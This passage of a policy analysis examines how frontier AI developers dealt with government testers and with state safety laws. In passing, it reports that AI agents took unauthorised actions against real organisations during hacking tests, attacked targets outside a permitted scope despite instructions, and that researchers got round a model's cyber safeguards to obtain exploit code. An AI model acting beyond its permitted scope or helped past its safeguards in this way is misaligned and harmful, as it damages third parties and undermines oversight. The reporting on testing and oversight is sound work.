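These years offer no good test of whether developers retaliate, because the testers published little that seriously embarrassed the developers. A better test came on 4 August 2026, when AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet while it was testing their hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

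AISI was a "trusted testing partner", so it could switch off the developers' misuse filters for these tests. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access. It accepted that its own choices had helped to cause the incident, which made the report less damaging to the companies, but the findings were still unwelcome, particularly for Anthropic.

AISI had told OpenAI the day before publishing. OpenAI (2026) publicly thanked the institute and said it looked forward to continuing the collaboration. It also announced a review of its approach to outside tests, including how it would assess requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review could have been a polite way to narrow AISI's access, but it was also a reasonable precaution, and AISI was tightening its own controls on internet access for the same reason.

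The next models show what the companies did.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | None before release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Reportedly held back until US tests, at the White House's request |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Being tested by 12 October |
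| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Tested before release |

OpenAI gave AISI pre-release access to another model after AISI published a critical finding about GPT-6 Astra. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the cyber filters off, and reported on 28 September that it attacked targets outside the permitted scope of a simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models had (Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)). OpenAI then gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The company confirmed this to the press after AISI published its results on 1 December (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). AISI ran those tests with the safeguards disabled too, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

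Neither AISI nor OpenAI has published when they agreed access to GPT-6 Astra. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it had "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", so the general terms probably predate the August report. The simulation probably came later, because it tested for much the same behaviour that AISI had discovered on 28 July, and AISI said that information from earlier incidents had proved valuable. If so, OpenAI left the filters off for AISI in August, while it was reviewing that practice. GPT-6.2 Astra is a clearer case, because OpenAI very probably provided it after both reports. An older agreement may have covered it, but the agreement was voluntary, so OpenAI could have ended it.

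### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it first, four weeks after AISI published a report whose most embarrassing findings were about Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had been given access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On timing alone, the decision is the best evidence for retaliation.

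But De Zoete told the committee that Anthropic had made clear at the release that no organisation outside the United States had access to the new model, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that week but didn't get the new model. If Anthropic had only wanted to punish AISI, it would have had no reason to exclude ENISA.

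The US government is a more likely cause. In June it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, and a British official confirmed this in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it had promised to coordinate with the US government on widening access to foreign partners as soon as possible (Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*).

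GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation badly, because it came out two days after Mythos 5.1 and AISI had tested it in advance. American testers may have finished with Astra sooner, or the policy may have been newer and looser than the official suggested. Anthropic may also have had reasons it hasn't disclosed. Retaliation therefore remains possible, but pressure from Washington explains more of what happened.

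If Washington was the cause, making milder requests would not have protected AISI. Under Premise 2, a government loses access by asking too much of a developer, but Britain seems to have lost access to Mythos 5.1 because another government put pressure on the developer. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more of this, and called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety tests mandatory. A British law requiring tests would at least give a developer a reason to resist the White House, though the developer would then face conflicting demands from two governments.

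The restriction seems to have eased in October. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he was very confident that access would continue, but acknowledged that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His statement doesn't establish that Anthropic had resumed giving AISI models before release, though de Zoete described the two organisations as in daily conversation. On 23 October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved.

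### Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests

On 23 July, before AISI's incident, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models. It had been investigating cases in which Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during its own tests, after a mistake left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. The halt has since ended.

Anthropic's halt was not withdrawal in the sense that premise 2 requires, because Anthropic wasn't responding to a demand from a tester or a government. AISI stopped its related tests on 28 July for much the same reason. Irregular, a private firm that tests models for OpenAI, paused its cyber tests after finding a similar fault. Anthropic's halt seems not to have extended to AISI, at least at first, since AISI's agents were using Mythos 5 in a cyber test from 25 to 28 July.

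A company could still use a safety pause as an excuse to keep testers out. The public loses the same information during a pause whatever the motive, so the best check is whether the tests resume and on what terms. Anthropic's tests resumed, but outsiders can't compare the terms.

### Confidential terms and unmade requests

AISI publishes what it found in a model, but much less about how long it had to test it, which version it received or what the developer refused. So OpenAI's review in August may have led to shorter tests or a ban on internet access without anyone outside noticing. AISI's later reports show only that OpenAI still let AISI switch off the safeguards.

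Testers may also avoid asking for what they expect a developer to refuse. Suppose AISI wants eight weeks with each model but believes a company will allow no more than four, so it asks for four. The company agrees every time, and the public record contains no refusals, although the company would have refused eight weeks. De Zoete told the committee that AISI's "trusted relationships" made its tests possible (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). An institute that relies on such relationships has a reason to be careful about what it requests, even if it is willing to publish bad news.

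No known agreement gives a government tester the power to stop a release. Developers have tolerated more inspection and criticism than a simple reading of premise 2 would predict, but they still decide what to do with the results. They might respond very differently if they could no longer make that decision.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI soon pledged to do the same. The evaluators could watch models being trained, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Both companies offered this deeper access within weeks of very bad publicity. Google, Meta and xAI made a vaguer promise in the accord that six companies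 signed at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)).

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, and Anthropic is paying for it. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard that Accenture appears to fail. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work. It acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled.

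The hardest bargaining was over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have employees observe the evaluators at work, and another would stop an evaluator from working inside two developers at once.

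One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could block the first embedded reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

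This is the only episode in which outsiders can follow, almost day by day, what happened when testers wanted more than a developer was offering. Anthropic seems to have made some concessions and did not cancel the plan. The account depends on anonymous sources, and Anthropic disputed that it covered all of the company's discussions. Public attention probably helped the testers, since Amodei would have found it awkward to abandon a promise he had made less than a month earlier. A government tester negotiating in private would not have that advantage.

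OpenAI had not named an embedded evaluator by mid-October. It was "actively finalizing contracts" and promised details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

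Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluator with an employee's access still depends on employees to explain where to look. Some proposals would make embedded evaluators mandatory, but a legal requirement would not by itself make staff willing to talk to them.

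## Company opposition to strict and mild state bills

Three state bills on catastrophic risk from frontier models provide a test of whether developers object less to milder requirements. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators weaken it.

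All three bills required the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to follow it. They differed in their other requirements and in their penalties for violations.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban |
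| Ability to shut a model down completely | Compulsory | Not in the bill | Not in the bill | Not in the bill |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |

The comparison is rough because more than the bills' strictness changed between 2024 and 2025. A new president had taken office, Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, and Newsom had commissioned an expert report that made a second bill easier to defend. Milder terms may therefore explain only part of any drop in opposition.

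### Objections to the first versions of SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100m to train. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) says a developer would have had to test such a model, limit any significant risks it found and be able to switch the model off. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have forbidden developers to stop employees from reporting an unreasonable risk to the attorney general. Earlier drafts were stricter, with duties that began before training and a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them, according to a June 2024 California State Assembly committee analysis.

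Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California". Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta publishes its models' weights, so it had more reason than most developers to fear being held responsible for what other people did with them.

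Investors campaigned more publicly. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, launched a website claiming that California's bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, disputed this because the criminal penalty was for lying to the state about a model's design or tests.

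Some of the objections were about strictness. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) attacked the size of the fines, the threat of perjury charges and the power to order a model's deletion. But the firm also had an objection that smaller fines would not have answered. The bill regulated companies for developing a model, even if they never sold it, and the firm argued that regulation should normally begin when a product reaches consumers.

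Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the companies were mainly worried about being held responsible for harm. "Liability is alien to tech," he told The Markup. Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote long letters but said little about whistleblower protections, although these could have led to embarrassing disclosures. The companies opposed particular provisions, and a drafter would need to know which ones before deciding what to give up.

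### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised support if legislators made all of its proposed changes. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the result. Anthropic wanted the bill to let developers decide what went into their safety plans and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so detailed rules might enforce the wrong ones.

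Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes, most of which correspond to Anthropic's requests.

| What Anthropic asked for | What Wiener changed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main duties to an existing state agency |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited fines to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk; the attorney general could still seek court orders |
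| Consider the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Accepted |
| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for computing power and models | Accepted |
| Exempt anyone who adapts an existing model for less than $10m, or 10% of its original cost if that is higher | Exempted anyone who spends less than $10m |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No change |
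| Drop identity checks on cloud providers' large customers | No change |
| Limit whistleblower protection to breaches of the safety plan and false statements about it | Reduced contractors' duties only |

Wiener also changed developers' duty from giving "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe to taking "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law.

Six days later Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He still disliked the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, but thought the burdens "likely to be manageable".

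Some supporters treated this favourable assessment as an endorsement, but Anthropic did not formally endorse the bill. Concessions changed a developer's position most clearly in this case. Anthropic already followed a safety policy much like the one the bill required, so the amended version would have changed little for the company while imposing similar duties on its competitors.

### What the concessions bought

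No other developer is known to have dropped its opposition because of the amendments. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* still listed OpenAI, Meta, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz as opponents. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, announced his support on 26 August, but he cited his long-standing belief that AI needed regulation, so the amendments probably did little to persuade him.

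OpenAI sent its letter of opposition on the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI (2024) praised the bill's focus on safety but proposed no changes to it. The company wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Wiener could not have met that objection by weakening the bill further.

Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the Frontier Model Division could change which models the bill covered. As a concession, Wiener gave this power to the Government Operations Agency, but NetChoice (2024), a trade group for internet companies, then attacked that agency for having it. Anthropic had suggested letting the agency use the power only to exempt more models.

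Members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto the bill acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct", according to a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). California's Senate approved the stricter bill by 32 votes to 1 in May and the amended one by 29 to 9 in August. The industry's campaign had grown in between, so the amendments may not have caused the drop in support, and the bill might have done even worse without them.

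Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have distinguished between risky and harmless uses. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view, close to OpenAI's main argument, that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security.

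Newsom gave the concessions little credit when he explained his veto. Wiener had kept smaller developers out of the bill partly to reassure the industry, but Newsom criticized its narrow coverage. Supporters who spoke anonymously to the blog Astral Codex Ten doubted that this was his real reason. They blamed wealthy investors, including Ron Conway, a Newsom donor who lobbied against the bill. These supporters had just lost the fight over the bill and had no direct evidence of what persuaded him. Nobody outside the governor's office can say whether he would have signed a milder SB 1047.

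None of the opponents is known to have withdrawn cooperation from the state or federal government in retaliation. On 29 August, eight days after OpenAI sent its letter, NIST announced the company's testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. That counts against premise 2. OpenAI may even have been more willing to sign because the agreement supported its case for leaving the subject to the federal government.

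### The response to SB 53

In a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), another tech trade group, the signatories had told Newsom before the veto that they "would even support doing something similar" in California the following year. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by Astral Codex Ten, suggested dividing the bill into audits, whistleblower protection and transparency rules. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took roughly that approach. It kept whistleblower protection and transparency but left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including liability for catastrophes, the ban on risky releases and the shutdown requirement.

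Large business and tech groups opposed even the milder bill, KQED (2025) reported. Legislators weakened it further by dropping a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 and limiting the main duties to developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue.

OpenAI did not reject SB 53 by name, but on 12 August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed either a safety agreement with a federal agency or a document such as the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had already committed to both. The code's safety chapter is stricter than SB 53 in several respects, but a testing agreement with a federal agency is voluntary and may not require a developer to publish a safety plan. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could have chosen the agreement and avoided most of what SB 53 required.

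On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Amodei told KQED that the bill made companies disclose how they tested for catastrophic risks, which "Anthropic actually already does". He thought the bill could go further, but preferred it to SB 1047, whose precise tests might have gone out of date.

SB 53 required less than Anthropic had been willing to accept the year before. In July 2024 the company accepted that a developer should share liability if its poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, but SB 53 included no such liability. Amodei had warned Newsom that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. The legislature may have had to settle for less to get the bill past other frontier developers, or past Newsom.

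The other companies' tone changed after Newsom signed the law. OpenAI welcomed it as a path toward consistency with federal rules, because it lets the state accept some federal incident reports in place of state ones. Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised the law's treatment of startups but repeated the firm's objection to regulating how companies develop models. OpenAI and Meta now had to obey the law, which gave them a reason to be polite about it, so their praise is weak evidence that they had wanted it.

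### The RAISE Act

Much of this happened again in New York with the RAISE Act. As passed, it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1bn in damage. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz derided it. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried about its breadth and its effect on smaller companies, although it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100m on training.

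Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill with the text of SB 53. The sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and secured a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. They lost the ban on risky releases, and the maximum fines fell by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and said that Congress should now pass a national law.

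| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, even after the amendments; wanted federal rules "rather than a patchwork" | Asked for exemptions; welcomed the law after signature | Welcomed the amended law |
| Anthropic | Wanted changes, then found that benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed before the final vote | Had concerns about the first version; welcomed the amended law |
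| Google | Opposed; feared one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" | No clear public position | No clear public position |
| Meta | Opposed; predicted that it would "deter AI innovation" | Called it a positive step after signature | No clear public position; funded campaigns against strict state AI laws |
| xAI or Musk | Musk supported it | No clear public position | No clear public position |
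| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised, with praise for its treatment of startups | Opposed; helped fund a campaign against its sponsor |

Developers opposed the milder bills less, as premise 2 predicts. But the table shows only what companies said about the bills, not whether they withdrew any cooperation. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since most of the friendly statements came after governors had signed the laws.

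### Compliance with SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central requirement was easy to meet at first because every frontier developer had already published a safety framework, in most cases to keep the promise it made at Seoul. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Wiener had said much the same about SB 1047 in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but companies that had made those commitments still opposed that bill. They may have disliked SB 1047's additional duties or preferred promises that no court could enforce.

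SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable of assisting cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

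OpenAI denied breaking the law. It acknowledged that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI did not believe this model could. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The case shows a weakness in letting developers write the standard that binds them. The state can hold a company to precise safeguards more easily than to a vague framework. The $1m fine also gives developers little reason to be careful, since it is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer that the main duties cover. SB 53 kept the developers' acceptance, but the value of what they accepted, M in the argument for mild demands, may be small. Still, the public can read the frameworks and check accusations, which it could not have done under a secret agreement.

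### Money spent against the sponsors of mild laws

Opposition from investors and some executives became more organised as the bills became milder. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It started with more than $100m in commitments and supported one national framework for AI in place of state laws.

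In November 2025 the group chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, and the group's network went on to spend millions of dollars against him. By then the RAISE Act was about as mild as SB 53, so weakening the bill had not protected him. The group may have wanted to discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills.

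Its advertisements attacked Bores mainly for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Their effect on his vote is therefore poor evidence of what voters thought about AI safety. Other politicians could still conclude that sponsoring a safety law might lead to an expensive campaign against them on an unrelated subject.

Besides its California fund, Meta set up the American Technology Excellence Project, a committee for races in several states. By early 2026 the company planned to spend about $65m on state politics. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20m in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and an affiliated committee backed Bores. The frontier developers were divided, so a legislator proposing a strict bill could expect support from one of them as well as attacks funded by others.

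### Patchwork or strictness

The companies' best reply is that they objected mainly to having 50 sets of state rules, not to strictness. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI pointed to about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year. Deadlines and definitions that differ between states do add to a company's costs without making anyone safer. Three large developers had also signed the whole EU code, which contains stricter safety duties than SB 53 but applies across 27 countries.

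OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 weakens this reply. After warning about a patchwork, the company encouraged states to write their own rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, which could vary from state to state just as much. Its separate reason for treating frontier models differently was that weapons and national security are federal responsibilities. That is a respectable argument, but it depends on which government has the expertise, not on how many sets of rules there are.

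The companies' requests to Congress are a better test, because if they only wanted consistency, they should have been willing to support a strict federal law. In the same letter, OpenAI named three federal bills it supported: one to give the AI Safety Institute a firmer legal basis, one to provide researchers with computing power, and one to fund AI education. None would have required OpenAI to make its models safer. In March 2025 the company proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and receive protection from state laws in return. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, though he had suggested federal licensing in 2023.

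In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. This preemption, or overriding of state law by federal law, would have given the companies consistency without any federal safety standard. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon supported the ban, while Anthropic opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. After another attempt in Congress failed that autumn, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

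A company could have supported the ban because it expected Congress to write a national safety law afterwards. But the ban would have removed one of the main reasons for Congress to hurry, because companies that already face state rules have more to gain from a national law. In 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time and gave this as a reason for California to go first. In 2024 and 2025, Google and Meta appeared to want lighter rules as well as more consistent ones, as did OpenAI in its dealings with Washington. Still, OpenAI and Google accepted the EU code, which suggests that they would have complied with rules stricter than SB 53 if one large government had imposed them.

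## Stricter terms developers met once they were binding

A developer can accept a safety rule by supporting it while legislators are still deciding, by dropping its opposition, perhaps after winning changes, or by obeying the rule regardless of its views. Premise 3, that governments can't obtain by law in time what developers refuse to give, concerns only obedience. Developers' compliance with a law they resent therefore counts against the premise, but a law they welcome because it requires nothing new of them doesn't test it.

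### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 with an outside audit requirement that two other states had dropped from their bills. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), California's legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, and New York dropped its audit clause during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

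Much of Illinois's law resembles California's, including the $500m revenue threshold and the duty to publish a safety plan and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the annual audit as the most significant addition. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who raises one. Fines reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

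The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that preceded the final law, sets the rules for the audit. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted copies of what the company publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company may make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

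OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 throughout. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set "a de facto national direction of travel", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier, partly because it didn't want states regulating frontier models separately. After the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised the bill's "enforceable accountability" in a statement that Capitol News Illinois quoted. Anthropic also sent representatives to the signing.

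Google, Meta and xAI appear to have taken no public position of their own. NetChoice and CCIA, trade groups to which Google and Meta have long belonged, opposed the bill. But a trade group's letter is weak evidence of what any one member would do. In May, NetChoice (2026) predicted that frontier development would move to "more hospitable jurisdictions". As with SB 1047, moving would achieve little, because the engrossed bill covers anyone who deploys a frontier model in the state.

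The groups' argument about feasibility was stronger. NetChoice (2026) wrote in its veto request that companies "cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist", and CCIA (2026) raised similar practical concerns. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, legislators had already clarified who could carry out an audit and how to protect proprietary information, but TechNet, another industry group, still objected. The NYU center replied that developers and auditors had until 2028 to work out methods. It also considered the audit modest, because an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told WTTW News that a company could pass its audit and still release something risky.

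So OpenAI and Anthropic gave up less than the word "audit" might suggest, since both already published frameworks and the audit mainly adds a fee and the risk of an embarrassing finding. In the same session OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI's two positions are compatible, because a company can budget for an audit but not for being sued over a disaster.

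SB 315 weakens premise 3 by showing that a legislature can keep a provision that most of the industry's trade groups oppose. It doesn't yet show that developers will comply with the provision, because auditors won't start work until almost 18 months after the signing. If new models arrive every six months, as Michelle Donelan estimated in 2023, developers will release three sets of them before the audits begin.

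### Two California laws that bind developers very little

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on outside assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, with the backing of OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizmodo, which described the bills as industry-approved, reports that SB 813 creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards and AB 1405 creates a register for checking auditors' credentials. CIO Dive adds that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that auditors on the register must meet standards of independence and integrity.

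The standards in SB 813 are voluntary, and the new duties in AB 1405 fall mainly on auditors, so support for the two bills is weak evidence of whether developers would accept strict terms. SB 813 may still become important, and Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote it, called it a "landmark law" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

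The laws could matter more combined with the Illinois audit. A developer that needs an auditor in 2028 could look for one on California's register, which would partly answer the complaint that no auditors exist. The engrossed Illinois bill also requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, so California's voluntary standards might become hard to ignore.

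### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 is a harder test than any of these laws because it was costly and sudden, and Anthropic could not negotiate its wording. On 9 June, the company had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

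The two sides dispute what happened next. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration issued the order because it had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix a problem. In both accounts, the model was still available when a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

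The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. It therefore suspended Fable 5 for about 18 days to obey the order, not as a voluntary safety pause. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

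The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

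Lawyers doubted that the power extended that far. Export rules cover the release of technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 online gets answers without seeing the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers, and Lawfare called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a ruling, appears to have negotiated instead of suing.

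Anthropic had behaved very differently in another dispute with the same administration. Earlier in 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon put it on a national security blacklist. The penalty for that refusal was lost business, whereas refusing Lutnick meant risking prosecution while the company was preparing a stock market listing. The difference in penalties probably explains much of the difference in behavior, though Anthropic's convictions about the two demands may also have differed.

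### Why the department lifted it

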